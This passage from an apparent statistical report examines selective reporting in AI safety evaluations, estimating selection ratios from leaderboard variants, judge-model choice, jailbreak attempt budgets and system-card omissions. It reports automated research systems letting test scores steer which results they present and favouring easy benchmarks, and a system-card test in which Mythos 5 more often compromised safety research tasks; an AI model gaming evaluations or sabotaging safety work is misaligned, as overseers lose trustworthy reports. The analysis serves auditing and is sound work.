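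Other models of the same project produce different estimates. Ingre and Nilsonne (2018), in *Estimating statistical power, posterior probability and publication bias of psychological research*, started from the 36% replication rate and inferred that power was 48 to 75% and that 41 to 62% of positive findings were true, which implies an FDR of 38 to 59%. With a range this wide, testing an estimator against the benchmark can reveal a large error but can't confirm a correction of five or ten percentage points.

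Counting how often repeats reverse the direction of the original result may be more practical for safety evaluations than it was in psychology. Rerunning a comparison on fresh prompts usually costs less than repeating an experiment on people, provided the developer still offers both models. Even a few dozen reruns would give an auditor an estimate that doesn't depend on the selection rule.

### Varying the selection ratio for *The Lancet*

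For medicine, Cao and colleagues used the *Lancet* p-values that Jager and Leek had mined from abstracts. The simple estimator gives 34.5% at a λ of 0.010, 29.6% at 0.025 and 26.0% at 0.035. To correct these figures, Cao and colleagues assumed a null share of 80%, a power of 80% and the step rule with a selection ratio of ρ. At a λ of 0.035 their corrections work out as follows:

| ρ | Bias (points) | Estimate minus bias |
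|---|---|---|
| 1 | +7.0 | 19.0% |
| 0.8 | +3.7 | 22.3% |
| 0.6 | +0.2 | 25.8% |
| 0.4 | −3.5 | 29.5% |

The first row agrees with Jager and Leek's estimate of 19% for the journal, which has a standard deviation of 3 points. The selection rule appears to matter only moderately in the table, since a ρ as low as 0.4 raises the FDR by about 10 points.

That is too optimistic, because the bias depends on the FDR, which is what the auditor is trying to find. More false findings mean a larger underestimate when ρ is below 1. The correction holds the null share at 80%, which fixes the FDR in advance. With a ρ of 0.4, a null share of 80% and a power of 80%, the true FDR would be 15% and the estimator would average 12%. The observed estimate is 26%, so those assumptions can't all be right. Subtracting the bias they imply gives 29.5%, which matches neither the assumed FDR nor the data.

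A consistent correction keeps ρ and power fixed and solves for the FDR that would produce the observed estimate. Cao and colleagues don't do this, and the figures below are a recalculation from their published estimate. For a ρ of 0.4, the steps are:

1. The estimate of 26.02% is the share of significant results above 0.035 multiplied by 0.05/0.015. The observed share is therefore 0.2602 × 0.3 = 7.81%.
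2. Among false findings, the published number is proportional to 0.025 + 0.4 × 0.025 = 0.035. The part above the cut-off is proportional to 0.4 × 0.015 = 0.006. So 17.14% of published false findings lie above 0.035.
3. For true findings, a power of 80% means γ = 0.0745. Before selection, 76.0% of tests of real effects give a p-value below 0.025, another 4.0% fall between 0.025 and 0.05, and 2.1% fall between 0.035 and 0.05. After selection, the share above the cut-off is 0.4 × 2.1 / (76.0 + 0.4 × 4.0) = 1.08%.
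4. The observed share must be a mixture of the two: 7.81 = FDR × 17.14 + (1 − FDR) × 1.08. Solving gives FDR = (7.81 − 1.08) / (17.14 − 1.08) = 41.9%.

At that FDR the bias is −16 points instead of −3.5. The same steps for the other selection ratios give:

| ρ | Estimate minus bias | FDR that fits the estimate | Null share this implies | Upper bound at any power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 19.0% | 18.9% | 79% | 26.0% |
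| 0.8 | 22.3% | 23.2% | 84% | 29.3% |
| 0.6 | 25.8% | 29.7% | 89% | 34.7% |
| 0.4 | 29.5% | 41.9% | 94% | 45.5% |

The two methods agree when ρ is 1, because a null share of 80% happens to fit the data there, but they diverge quickly as ρ falls. Lowering ρ from 1 to 0.4 raises the FDR by 23 points, more than twice the increase given by the subtraction. The upper bound, the estimate divided by r0, never falls below the fitted FDR, but the subtraction can give a value that is too low. The auditor can't tell from its output when the assumed null share has stopped fitting the data.

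The fitted FDR still depends on the cut-off. Cao and colleagues tried five cut-offs from 0.010 to 0.045, and the estimates ranged from 19% to 25% with a ρ of 1 and from 30% to 48% with a ρ of 0.4. They give no standard errors for the *Lancet* estimates, so it is hard to tell how much of this variation is noise.

### Varying power at the same time

The fitted FDRs still assume a power of 80%, which nobody measured for these results. If the power was 60%, more of the p-values above 0.035 belong to true findings, and with a ρ of 1 the fitted FDR drops from 19% to 8%. The agreement with Jager and Leek therefore depends on the assumed power. This table repeats the calculation for several combinations at a λ of 0.035, letting the null share take whatever value fits:

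| ρ | Power 50% | Power 60% | Power 80% | Power 90% | Power 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 8% | 19% | 23% | 26% |
| 0.8 | 6% | 14% | 23% | 27% | 29% |
| 0.6 | 16% | 22% | 30% | 32% | 35% |
| 0.4 | 32% | 36% | 42% | 44% | 46% |

The 0% entry means true findings alone would account for the whole estimate. The column for 100% power repeats the upper bound.

Lower power reduces the fitted FDR and a lower ρ raises it, so the two effects can cancel. A power of 60% with a ρ of 0.6 gives an FDR of 22%, nearly the same as a power of 90% with a ρ of 1. An auditor who varies only ρ, at a power of 80%, would report a range of 19% to 42%. One who varies only power, at a ρ of 1, would report 0% to 26% and could conclude that false findings are a minor problem. Neither auditor would test high power together with strong selection, where the FDR reaches 44% or more.

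Varying power and ρ together also shows where better information would help. At a ρ of 1, raising the power from 50% to 90% moves the answer by 23 points, but at a ρ of 0.4 it moves the answer by only 12. If an auditor suspects strong selection within the significant range, refining the power estimate helps relatively little, and evidence about ρ is more useful.

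## Whether the selection rule can be estimated from the published results

An auditor who could estimate the selection ratio ρ from the published results would not need to assume a value for it. Economists have found conditions under which the selection rule can be estimated this way, but also kinds of selection that an auditor cannot detect from published results, however many are collected.

### Comparing each result with its repeat

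*Identification of and Correction for Publication Bias* (Andrews and Kasy, 2019) gives two ways to estimate how the chance of publication depends on a result's z-score.

The first uses repeats. Suppose researchers run every study twice with the same precision and publish everything. A pair with a z-score of 2.5 in the original and 1.0 in the repeat is then exactly as likely as a pair with 1.0 first and 2.5 second. Selection breaks this symmetry because it acts only on the original. If journals publish all significant results and a tenth of the others, pairs in which only the original is significant will outnumber pairs in which only the repeat is by ten to one. For any two z-scores a and b,

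μ(b) / μ(a) = (density of pairs with original b and repeat a) / (density of pairs with original a and repeat b)

This holds whatever the true effects are. It gives the ratios between the publication probabilities but not their absolute sizes, and the FDR estimators need only the ratios.

An auditor could estimate ρ in this way, but would need many repeats. With 100 published significant results, all of real effects tested with 80% power, and a ρ of 0.5, about 8 pairs would have an original p-value below 0.025 and a repeat between 0.025 and 0.05, and about 4 would have the reverse. The ratio of 4 to 8 matches ρ, but if ρ were 1, twelve such pairs would still split at least that unevenly 39% of the time. Fitting a full model to all the pairs uses more of the data but requires assuming a shape for the distribution of true effects.

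### Comparing precise studies with imprecise ones

The second method needs only the original estimates and their standard errors. If effects are equally large in precise and imprecise studies, the imprecise ones should show the same spread of estimates plus extra noise. Selection changes this pattern. If only significant results are published, a study with a standard error of 2 percentage points can report a gap of 4 points, but one with a standard error of 5 needs a gap of about 10. Selection can therefore be detected from the small gaps missing among the imprecise studies.

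Andrews and Kasy applied both methods to 18 economics experiments and to 73 of the psychology experiments that the Open Science Collaboration repeated. The table gives the chance of publication relative to that of a result significant at 0.05.

| Results | From repeats | From differing precision |
|---|---|---|
| Economics, p above 0.05 | 2.9% | 3.8% |
| Psychology, p above 0.10 | 0.9% | 1.7% |
| Psychology, p between 0.05 and 0.10 | 21% | 31% |

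The two methods rely on different assumptions, so their agreement supports both. But an auditor needs ρ, and none of these numbers is an estimate of it. With so few studies, Andrews and Kasy had to simplify the selection rule, so they gave every significant result the same chance of publication, which assumes that ρ is 1. An auditor could add a step at 0.025 to the model, but would then have to estimate ρ from the few results near the step.

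Larger collections can also give unstable answers. In 1,000 estimates of how minimum wages affect employment, significant negative effects were about three times as likely to be published as non-significant ones. For significant positive effects, the estimated relative chance of publication was 0.70, 0.23 or 1.17, depending on the model used for the true effects.

### When selection depends on more than the z-score

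Both methods assume that estimates are normally distributed with correct standard errors, and that an original result's chance of publication depends only on its z-score. The method based on repeats also requires the repeating teams to report every outcome. The method based on precision requires true effects to be unrelated to standard errors, which is doubtful for AI safety evaluations. Evaluators who expect a small improvement have a reason to use more prompts, and costly agent tests may have both fewer tasks and different effects.

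The assumption about z-scores fails if a researcher runs two versions of an experiment and always reports the more significant one. Whether the first version is reported then depends on the result of the second, which depends on the true effect.

Andrews and Kasy (2017), in an earlier version of *Identification of and Correction for Publication Bias*, show that the selection rule can't be recovered in this case. Suppose evaluators run 800 tests of remedies that do nothing and publish half of the 40 significant results. The published record looks the same as if they had run 400 such tests and published all 20 significant results. Repeats can't reveal the rule, but with enough of them an auditor could still recover the distribution of true effects among the published results, which is what the FDR depends on.

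Andrews and Kasy tested their simpler model against this more general one and never rejected the simpler model. But with 18 and 73 studies, the tests could easily have missed a sizable departure from it.

### Reporting the larger of two results

Stefan Faridani's *When is p-hacking detectable?*, first posted in 2025 and revised in November 2026, examines what can be learned from the histogram of published test statistics without repeats. It calls selection undetectable if some literature without selection, but with different true effects, would produce exactly the same histogram.

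In the simplest example, each researcher studies one true effect, measured in standard errors. The true effects follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The researcher computes two test statistics, each equal to the true effect plus its own standard normal noise, and reports the larger. Write Z₁ for the true effect and Z₂ and Z₃ for the two noise terms. The reported statistic is

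T = Z₁ (true effect) + max(Z₂, Z₃) (noise, after choosing the larger)

Now imagine a second literature in which researchers run one test each and report it honestly, but the true effects are distributed like the larger of two standard normal draws:

T = max(Z₂, Z₃) (true effect) + Z₁ (noise)

The sums are identical, so the two literatures have the same histogram. True effects average zero in the first and 0.56 standard errors in the second, but no test that uses only the histogram can distinguish the two literatures, even with unlimited data.

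The example extends to researchers who report the largest of k statistics that have a correlation of c with one another, given the true effect. If the true effects include an independent normal component with variance s², the selection is undetectable whenever

s² ≥ (1 − c)(1 − 1/k)

Hiding two uncorrelated attempts takes a variance of 0.5 in the true effects, but hiding two attempts with a correlation of 0.8 takes only 0.1. Reanalyzing the same data gives highly correlated results, so less variation in the true effects can hide it.

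The condition does not cover the model used for FDR estimation, in which a share of effects is exactly zero. When every effect is zero and researchers report the largest of eight independent statistics, the reported values have a variance of 0.37. Values reported without selection always have a variance of at least 1, so a large enough sample would reveal the selection.

Some research practices can't be detected from published results, whatever the true effects are. Suppose every remedy in a literature is useless and researchers report standard errors half the correct size. About 33% of the tests would be significant, and the histogram of z-scores would match that of an honestly reported literature in which the effects vary with a variance of 3 and almost none is exactly zero. The false discovery rate is 100% in the first literature and zero in the second, but the simple estimator with a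 cut-off of 0.025 would average 40% in both. Safety evaluations that ignore variation between judge models could understate standard errors in this way without anyone intending it.

### Selection at a threshold

By contrast, when researchers make a second attempt only if the first falls short of 1.96, the histogram has a jump at 1.96. Honest reporting can't produce a jump, because normal noise smooths out any distribution of true effects, so this kind of selection is always detectable with enough data.

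If the selection rule is a series of steps, the size of each jump also gives the relative chance of publication on its two sides. Andrews and Kasy compared the histogram bars on either side of 1.96 for the economics experiments and found a fourfold jump, but their full model implied that significant results were more than 30 times as likely to appear. A gap this large is not surprising with 18 studies, but it shows that a rule estimated from a few bars may be unreliable.

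An auditor also learns little about ρ from a jump at 0.05. The jump appears whenever authors leave non-significant results unpublished, and that practice doesn't bias the simple estimator. A jump at 0.025 would be informative, but a gradual preference for smaller p-values produces no jump anywhere.

### A lower bound on selection but no upper bound on harm

Faridani also considers an editor who publishes each result with probability u, the chance that the true effect is positive given the test statistic. If the true effects again have mean 0 and standard deviation 1, the histogram is identical to that of a literature in which every effect is positive and every result is published, even though a third of the published results come from negative effects. To derive that share, note that u is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, so half of all results are published. The chance that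 a result is published and has a negative effect is the average of u(1 − u), which is 1/6, and 1/6 divided by 1/2 is 1/3.

The editor could use any other cut-off instead of zero. With a cut-off of c, the histogram would match a literature in which every true effect exceeds c. If the true effects have no upper limit, c can be arbitrarily large, so the histogram alone can't be used to bound how much selection has exaggerated the effects. Worst-case bounds exist, but calculating them requires the number of unpublished results.

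Adding the standard errors doesn't help estimate the selection rule if the editor also uses them to select results. This doesn't contradict Andrews and Kasy's second method, which assumes that selection depends only on the z-score. The editor needs a correct idea of how the true effects are distributed, so few real editors will follow the rule exactly.

Published results can be used to put a lower bound on how many results researchers selected. *Theoretical Contributions to Meta-Analysis for Research Transparency* (Kudrin, 2023) starts from the caliper test, which compares the number of results just above a threshold with the number just below. Honest reporting can also produce a surplus just above the threshold when some effects are absent and others are about 2.5 standard errors. Kudrin therefore first works out the largest surplus that honest reporting could produce, whereas the usual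 test treats any surplus as suspicious.

For example, among 1,000 honest results, the band from 1.96 to 2.16 can hold on average at most about 10 more than the band from 1.76 to 1.96. Suppose an auditor finds 100 of 1,000 published results in the upper band and 40 in the lower. The surplus is 60, about 50 more than honest reporting would produce. Sampling error aside, at least 5% of the results must then be selected. The true share could be far higher, because that minimum assumes every selected result landed in the upper band. *Testing for and Evaluating the Extent of Selective Reporting* (Kudrin, 2025) illustrates the problem with two literatures in which researchers selected half the results. Researchers in one select at a threshold, while those in the other report the smallest p-value, and the two histograms look very different.

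### Why tests often miss selection

Selection that is detectable in principle can still be hard to find. If true effects vary over a continuous range, a slight change in their distribution can have almost the same effect on the published results as a small amount of selection. Faridani shows that when the share of selective reporters is of the order of 1/√n, where n is the number of results, no valid test detects selection more often than it raises a false alarm. For 300 results, 1/√n is about 6%, which is a rough guide to the scale of the problem, not an exact cutoff.

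In simulations from Kudrin's 2023 dissertation, in a chapter written with Elliott and Wüthrich, the chance of detecting selective reporting depended heavily on how researchers selected their results. Each simulated collection contained 5,000 p-values from tests of effects that did not exist, and half the researchers searched through different sets of control variables. When they stopped searching at the first significant result, the best test detected the selection 70% of the time, and a common test for a surplus of p-values just below 0.05 detected it 8% of the time. When they always reported the smallest p-value, which is the method that makes the simple estimator too low, no test detected the selection more than 5% of the time, the rate of false alarms.

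### Economics and medicine

Faridani proposes a projection test, which measures the distance between the observed histogram and the nearest one that honest reporting could produce. Given enough data, it finds every detectable kind of selection.

Faridani applied the test to 19,155 test statistics from 641 articles in leading economics journals. It detected distortions in all four research designs, including randomized trials, and under all four ways of handling rounded numbers. Seven older tests detected no distortions once Faridani added random noise to undo the rounding. Even the research design with the fewest test statistics had 2,775, far more than an audit of safety evaluations is likely to collect.

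The test found no distortion (p = 0.99) in 17,680 outcomes from 5,310 medical trials with at least 100 participants each. The trials came from Cochrane reviews, which try to include unpublished results, so there may have been less selection to find. The result shows that the test does not find distortion in every large collection, but it doesn't show that these trials were free of selection. It is even weaker evidence about the p-values in medical abstracts, which are reported more selectively.

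Finding a distortion doesn't identify the selection rule. The economics result leaves open whether authors searched for significant results or journals rejected insignificant ones. Many invalid standard errors could also distort a histogram.

### What finance researchers could estimate

The economist Andrew Chen (2018), in *Do t-Statistic Hurdles Need to be Raised?*, examined a related problem using 183 published predictors of stock returns, all with test statistics above 1.96. Estimating the null share requires knowing how many results fell below 1.96, which researchers have to extrapolate from the published ones. When Chen repeatedly resampled the data and refitted the model, the middle 90% of the null share estimates ranged from 0 to 70%.

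The data barely constrain the null share, the proportion of tested effects that are absent, because tests of absent effects rarely produce large statistics. In an earlier model of the same field, a test statistic of 4 was about 280 times as probable for a real effect as for an absent one. That model put the null share at 44%, but setting it to zero and changing nothing else barely altered the distribution of statistics above 2.57. The likelihood, which measures how well each set of parameters explains the data, is therefore nearly the same for very different null shares.

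Chen could say much more about the published findings themselves. With 95% confidence, at most 22% were false, and selection had inflated their test statistics by at most 28%. *Most claimed statistical findings in cross-sectional return predictability are likely true* (2022) puts the share of false findings at no more than 25%, based on summary statistics in eight of nine earlier studies, and at no more than 9% with a more refined method.

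We should not expect equally tight limits for safety evaluations. Chen assumed that all results with test statistics above 2.58 were equally likely to be published, and that those between 1.96 and 2.58 were one-third to two-thirds as likely. The second assumption came from intuition, but relaxing it changed little, probably because so many of the published statistics were large. The limits would depend on it much more in a collection with many p-values between 0.01 and 0.05. Chen also warns that the argument weakens when the null share is 90% or higher.

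### What an auditor can infer from a smooth histogram

A smooth histogram in a large collection is evidence against heavy selection at a sharp threshold, but not evidence that ρ is 1. In a small collection, even a real step can look smooth. The table gives the histograms for the two literatures compared in the background section. Both have 80% power and 186 published significant results, but the FDR is 16% in the first and 6% in the second.

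| p-value | ρ = 0.5, null share 80% | ρ = 1, null share 50% |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 0.0125 | 154 | 161 |
| 0.0125 to 0.025 | 18 | 11 |
| 0.025 to 0.0375 | 7 | 8 |
| 0.0375 to 0.05 | 7 | 6 |

The two literatures differ mainly in that seven results move from the first bar to the second. If the first literature were real, a typical sample of these counts would be only about five times as probable under the correct description as under the other. Even that ratio assumes the auditor knows the tests' power, and a mixture of strong and weak tests could narrow the difference further.

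Better evidence about ρ has to come from outside the published p-values. The most direct source is a developer's record of every comparison it ran. As Andrews and Kasy point out, anyone who can see the unpublished results can estimate the selection rule by checking how often results are published at different z-scores. A registry that lists the tests without their results would supply only the missing count. The auditor can also repeat the evaluations with fresh prompts, but has to report every repeat. If a developer offers neither its records nor access to its models, the auditor has to assume a range for ρ and justify it using what is known about how developers and journals choose results.

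## Choosing plausible selection rules for AI safety evaluations

No published study appears to have measured the selection ratio ρ for AI safety evaluations, so an auditor has to estimate a plausible range from evidence about related practices, such as how many model variants developers test privately and how freely researchers choose their judge models. Most of this evidence comes from outside safety, but it suggests how many attempts may lie behind a published result, and the auditor can convert that number into a value of ρ.

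### From a number of attempts to a selection ratio

Take an evaluator who makes K independent comparisons of a remedy that does nothing and publishes only the smallest p-value. The chance that this p-value is below 0.025 is 1 − 0.975^K, and the chance that it lies between 0.025 and 0.05 is 0.975^K − 0.95^K. With a single comparison the two chances are equal. Dividing the second by the first gives the selection ratio:

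ρ = (0.975^K − 0.95^K) / (1 − 0.975^K)

| Attempts | Chance of at least one significant result | ρ |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 1 |
| 5 | 23% | 0.90 |
| 10 | 40% | 0.79 |
| 27 | 75% | 0.51 |
| 56 | 94% | 0.25 |

These ratios describe only false findings, which is all the auditor needs for the upper bound on the FDR. They are better treated as the low ends of ranges than as best guesses, because attempts usually share prompts or a baseline model, and that dependence moves ρ closer to 1. ρ also moves closer to 1 when evaluators care about only one direction. A developer who wants to show that its own model is safer has no use for a significant result in the rival's favor, which raises ρ from 0.51 to 0.72 with 27 attempts. If evaluators stop at their first significant result, ρ is 1 or slightly more, however many attempts they were prepared to make.

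### Private model variants

The clearest count of hidden attempts comes from the Chatbot Arena leaderboard. In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) found that Meta tested 27 private variants there shortly before it released Llama 4. Including a separate leaderboard for image tasks brings Meta's total to 43. Google tested 10 variants between January and March 2025, and academic labs tested none. Developers did not have to publish the scores of the variants they abandoned.

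To find out how much a second attempt can help, the team submitted two identical copies of a model made by Cohere, where several of the authors work. One copy scored 1,069 and the other 1,052, with four other models ranked between them. The gap is due to chance and well within the margins of error of about 20 points each way, but a developer who published only the higher score would still have gained several places in the ranking. Two slightly different versions of a larger model scored 1,097 and 1,059, with nine models between them. The paper's simulated gains are harder to use because one passage gives about 100 points for 10 variants and another gives about 50 points for 20.

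Arena scores measure what people prefer, so they aren't direct evidence about safety testing. But a developer with many candidate versions of a model will probably run safety tests on more than one of them. Choosing the safest version is acceptable, and the public should want it if the versions really differ. The problem is publishing the score used to make that choice without retesting the chosen version on new prompts.

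If Meta's 27 variants were 27 independent safety comparisons, ρ would be between 0.51 and 0.72, depending on whether the developer cared about both directions. Variants of one model share most of their training, so their scores tend to be correlated and the true ratio is probably higher. A range of 0.5 to 1 therefore seems reasonable for claims that a new model is safer. *How Sensitive Are LLM Leaderboard Claims to Hidden Model Selection?* (Yang and Chen, 2026) calculates how many hidden variants a published lead can withstand.

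### Judges, prompts and attack budgets

Evaluators can also make many attempts with a single model by changing how they grade its answers. In *Large Language Model Hacking*, Baumann, Röttger and colleagues (2025) measured how much this freedom matters in social science, where researchers increasingly use language models to label texts. They had 18 models repeat 37 labeling tasks from 21 published studies, such as deciding whether a text takes a particular political stance, under several wordings of the prompt. They used the resulting 13 million labels to test 2,361 hypotheses about differences between groups of texts, and compared each conclusion with the one the original labels supported.

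Researchers who picked a reasonable model and prompt without looking at the results would have reached a wrong conclusion for about 31% of the hypotheses with the best models and about 50% with the smallest. The risk varied from 5% for detecting humor to more than 65% for some ways of classifying ideology. It was highest, at nearly 70%, for p-values close to 0.05. The simple estimator uses this part of the histogram to count false findings.

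Deliberate choice could distort results far more. By choosing among the tested models and a few prompt wordings, a researcher could have produced a significant result for 94.4% of the hypotheses with no true effect and hidden 98.1% of the true effects. For 68.3% of the true differences, some combination of model and prompt wording gave a significant result in the wrong direction.

Prompt design explained less than 1% of the variation in error risk, which fits Messing's finding that the wording of the grading prompt barely affected average safety scores. A choice that hardly matters on average can still move a p-value from 0.06 to 0.04, and a researcher who sees the results before choosing the wording will know which version does it. In *Prompt-Hacking*, an opinion paper without data, Kosch and Feger (2025) warn about researchers who adjust prompts until the output fits a known hypothesis.

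The 94.4% figure can be roughly converted to a value of ρ. An evaluator would need about 56 independent tests of an absent effect to get at least one significant result that often, and reporting the smallest of the 56 p-values gives a ρ of 0.25. The true value could be lower, because a judge model can make systematic errors, which produce p-values far below 0.05 in large datasets. An evaluator who stops at the first success would instead produce a slight excess of p-values just under 0.05, which corresponds to a ρ of up to about 1.2. So for results that depend on one judge model, the auditor could try values of ρ from 0.25 to 1.2.

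Safety evaluations may be less exposed than this suggests. When one judge grades both models in a comparison, part of its error cancels out. Human grading also leaves researchers fewer alternative results to choose from. Baumann and colleagues found a false positive rate of about 10% with 100 human labels alone, compared with 30 to 40% when researchers mixed human and machine labels without correction. An auditor with enough data could group human-graded results separately and use a narrower range for them.

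Researchers who study jailbreaks, which are prompts that get around a model's safety training, can also vary the number of attempts. *EvalSafetyGap* points out that reported success depends on this number, as well as on the judge and on what the attacker can access. An attack that works 3% of the time has a 95% chance of succeeding at least once in 100 independent attempts. Both figures are correct, but the second is much more striking. Researchers who publish attacks gain from large effects, so ρ is more likely to be below 1 than above it. Nobody seems to have counted how many attacks, budgets and judges researchers try before they publish, so the best an auditor can do is borrow the low end of 0.25 from the labeling study.

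### Automated research systems

Some published results now come from AI systems that design an experiment, run it and write the paper. *The More You Automate, the Less You See* (Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah, 2025) tested whether two such systems, Agent Laboratory and The AI Scientist v2, use test scores to choose which results to report. Machine learning researchers normally use a training set to fit a model and a validation set to choose between versions. They keep the test set for a single final measurement, because a test score that influenced the choice tends to be too high.

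The experiment used an invented task about sequences of colored shapes, so that the systems could not have seen it in their training data. The team took five candidate results from each of 20 research projects, ranked from best to worst on all three sets. It asked the systems to pick one, then swapped the test scores so that the best candidate had the worst score and the worst candidate had the best. A system that ignored test scores would have made the same choices after the swap.

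Both systems' picks changed after the swap. The AI Scientist v2 picked the best candidate in 82% of 200 trials before the swap and in 31.5% after it, while its picks of the worst candidate rose from 0% to 49%. Agent Laboratory was less sensitive, with its picks of the best candidate falling from 78.5% to 43.5% and its picks of the worst rising from 1% to 10%.

Always reporting the best of five candidates gives a ρ of 0.90, so the experiment by itself suggests mild selection. But an automated system can easily run more candidates, and 27 would bring ρ down to about 0.5. The auditor can try values of ρ from 0.5 to 1, though both systems date from 2025 and the experiment involved no safety evaluations. Newer systems may handle test scores better or search through many more candidates.

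The AI Scientist v2 also tended to choose easy benchmarks. When the prompt listed the best previous score on each benchmark, 47% of its choices came from the easiest of five difficulty levels, compared with 18% when the prompt left those scores out. This selection happens before any p-value exists, so no value of ρ describes it. In a safety evaluation, it would mean choosing tests that nearly any model passes.

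Automated research systems can log every run. Luo and colleagues had a language model check finished projects for this kind of selection. It was right 53.5% of the time when given only the paper, hardly better than guessing, and 70% of the time when also given the logs and code. An auditor who can get the logs may be able to count the attempts instead of assuming a range.

### What developers leave out of their reports

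Developers publish many of their safety results in system cards, and several groups have checked what these documents omit. Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025), in *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, compared reports on OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro with STREAM, a reporting standard for tests of whether a model could help someone make chemical or biological weapons. Eight of the 23 criteria were fully met by at least one developer, and another eight were only partly met. No developer met the other seven, which include giving a sample question, describing in full how the testers got the best performance out of the model, and stating what result would have changed the conclusion.

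Staufer, Reuel and colleagues (2025), in *Audit Cards*, scored 20 evaluation reports published between 2023 and 2025 by developers and outside testers. They gave each item 0 for no information, 1 for a little and 2 for a thorough account. Descriptions of what the evaluators tested averaged 1.25, while descriptions of the evaluators' access and resources averaged 0.35. The average was 0.15 for how the evaluators were chosen and paid, which 17 of the 20 reports did not cover at all.

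Both studies measured missing details, but a developer that never explains its grading may still have published every comparison it ran, so the scores can't be converted into a ρ. The scores mainly show how often an auditor will be unable to recompute a p-value or find out who had an interest in the outcome.

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) comes closer to counting missing evaluations. The institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, looked at nine companies' leading models as of early June 2026. It found no mention of independent review of any of the nine companies' internal safety evaluations. It found no published tests of dangerous capabilities in biology, cybersecurity or AI research for the models from DeepSeek, Alibaba and Mistral. OpenAI and Meta reported such tests but nothing on manipulation. The institute also warns that developers have an incentive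 to under-report alarming results, because they control both the tests and what the public learns about them.

"Not mentioned" could mean that a company never ran the test, or that it ran the test and disliked the result. Only the second is selection in the sense of μ(p), and the index can't separate the two. Some omissions are clearly harmless. For example, Google DeepMind dropped two of the seven tasks in a test of AI research skills because they required internet access, and said so in its report.

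Developers do publish unwelcome results, though not always where readers will notice them. *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, from the Norwegian research center Simula, highlights a British government institute's test in which Mythos 5 was about seven times more likely than older versions to compromise safety research tasks. Anthropic included the finding in its system card, but according to Simula it appeared quietly, beneath a reassuring headline. Simula found comparable setbacks in OpenAI's documentation for GPT-5.5.

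If an auditor takes the first suitable comparison from each summary to avoid cherry-picking, the sample will reflect the developer's choice of what to emphasize. For system cards, it would be better to draw one comparison at random from the whole document and repeat the estimate with several draws. If the headline comparisons have smaller p-values than the random ones, the difference roughly indicates how strongly the developer selects within its own reports. It does not account for results that the developer left out of the document.

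For favorable comparisons in system cards, an auditor with no count of withheld results can do little better than use the range of 0.4 to 1 that Cao and colleagues tried for *The Lancet*. No evidence about AI developers supports the lower limit of 0.4.

### When the reassuring result is the non-significant one

All these ranges assume that a small p-value helps a result get published. That is a fair assumption for attack papers and for claims that a new training method works. But a developer that wants to show its model adds no danger hopes to find "no significant increase", so it has a reason to prefer large p-values. The same company can therefore select in both directions within one system card.

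For this second kind of claim, the FDR is the wrong measure, because it counts false alarms among significant results and the claims in question are non-significant. The relevant error is a null result that hides a real increase in danger. Call the expected share of such results among the published null results the false reassurance rate. If every non-significant result has the same chance of publication, then

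False reassurance rate = (1 − power) × (1 − π0) / [(1 − power) × (1 − π0) + 0.95 × π0]

Suppose 1,000 tests are run at the 5% significance level with 30% power, and half of them have a real effect to detect. Of the 500 tests with a real effect, 350 miss it, and of the 500 without one, 475 correctly give null results. So 350 of the 825 null results, or 42%, are falsely reassuring. This happens even before any results are hidden, because the tests are too weak to detect most of the effects.

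Statistical power is defined only for a stated effect size, so the auditor first has to decide how large an increase in danger would matter, then calculate the chance that the test would have detected it.

Selection can make the rate worse, but only some kinds do. If the developer withholds all its significant results, readers lose the warnings, but the null results that remain are as reliable as they were before. A preference for larger p-values among the null results would even lower the rate, since tests of real effects produce fewer of them. The damage comes from repeating a test until it finds nothing. This table gives the false reassurance rate when half the tests have a real effect and the developer reports "no significant increase" if any of several independent attempts allows it:

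| Power of each test | One attempt | Up to 3 attempts | Up to 10 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 42% | 49% | 50% |
| 50% | 34% | 47% | 50% |
| 80% | 17% | 33% | 47% |
| 95% | 5% | 12% | 29% |

If the false reassurance rate reaches 50%, a published null result is worthless, because half the tests had a real effect to begin with. Repetition adds little harm to weak tests, which start close to that limit, but it harms strong tests much more. Even at 80% power, which would normally count as good, three attempts nearly double the false reassurance rate.

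The results on labeling suggest that such repetition would be easy. Baumann and colleagues could hide true effects slightly more often than they could invent false ones. Even when no one was trying to hide an effect, the labels missed a true one in 31 to 59% of cases, depending on model size. An unreliable judge therefore lowers the power of a safety test, which makes a finding of no difference less informative.

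The choice of test format can have the same effect. OpenAI reported that o3 and its predecessor o1 both scored 59% on a virology test in which the model picks one correct answer. The test's creators later used a harder format, in which the model must identify every correct answer, and o3 scored 44% while o1 scored 35%. Reed and colleagues suggest that scores on the easier format may have reached their ceiling. They also note that the test's creators recommended the harder format only after OpenAI's report, so OpenAI's use of the easier one is not evidence that it meant to hide an improvement. A reader of the original report would still have concluded that o3 was no better than o1 at troubleshooting virology experiments.

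An auditor should estimate the false reassurance rate from power, because estimating it from the published p-values by reversing the simple estimator makes the AI models look safer than they are. The reversed estimator counts null results with a p-value above 0.5 as tests of absent effects and multiplies their number by 0.95/0.5 to get the total. But weak tests of real effects also produce large p-values. In the example with 30% power, the mixture model puts 45% of the null results above 0.5, so the estimator attributes 86% of the null results to absent effects and puts the false reassurance rate at 14%, when it is really 42%. The same error makes the FDR estimate too cautious.

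Developers can avoid the problem by stating a margin and testing the hypothesis that danger has risen by at least that much. A reassuring result then requires a small p-value, so a weak test no longer helps the developer, and the methods for estimating the FDR apply again.

### Human uplift trials

The issue is most pressing for human uplift trials, which compare how well people perform a potentially dangerous task with and without help from AI. Earlier public studies, including one by Patwardhan and colleagues at OpenAI in 2024, mostly tested written planning and finding information. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, put 153 novices in a laboratory for eight weeks in the summer of 2025. The participants worked alone on tasks that together resemble the steps for making a virus from its genetic sequence. All of them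 had the internet, and half also had the leading language models of the time with their safety filters turned off.

The main outcome was completing the three core tasks. Four of the 77 people with AI completed them (5.2%), as did five of the 76 without (6.6%), for a one-sided p-value of 0.76. The headline "AI gave novices no significant help" would be fair, but the 95% interval for the ratio of the two success rates runs from 0.24 to 2.62, so the trial can't rule out that AI more than doubled the chance of success.

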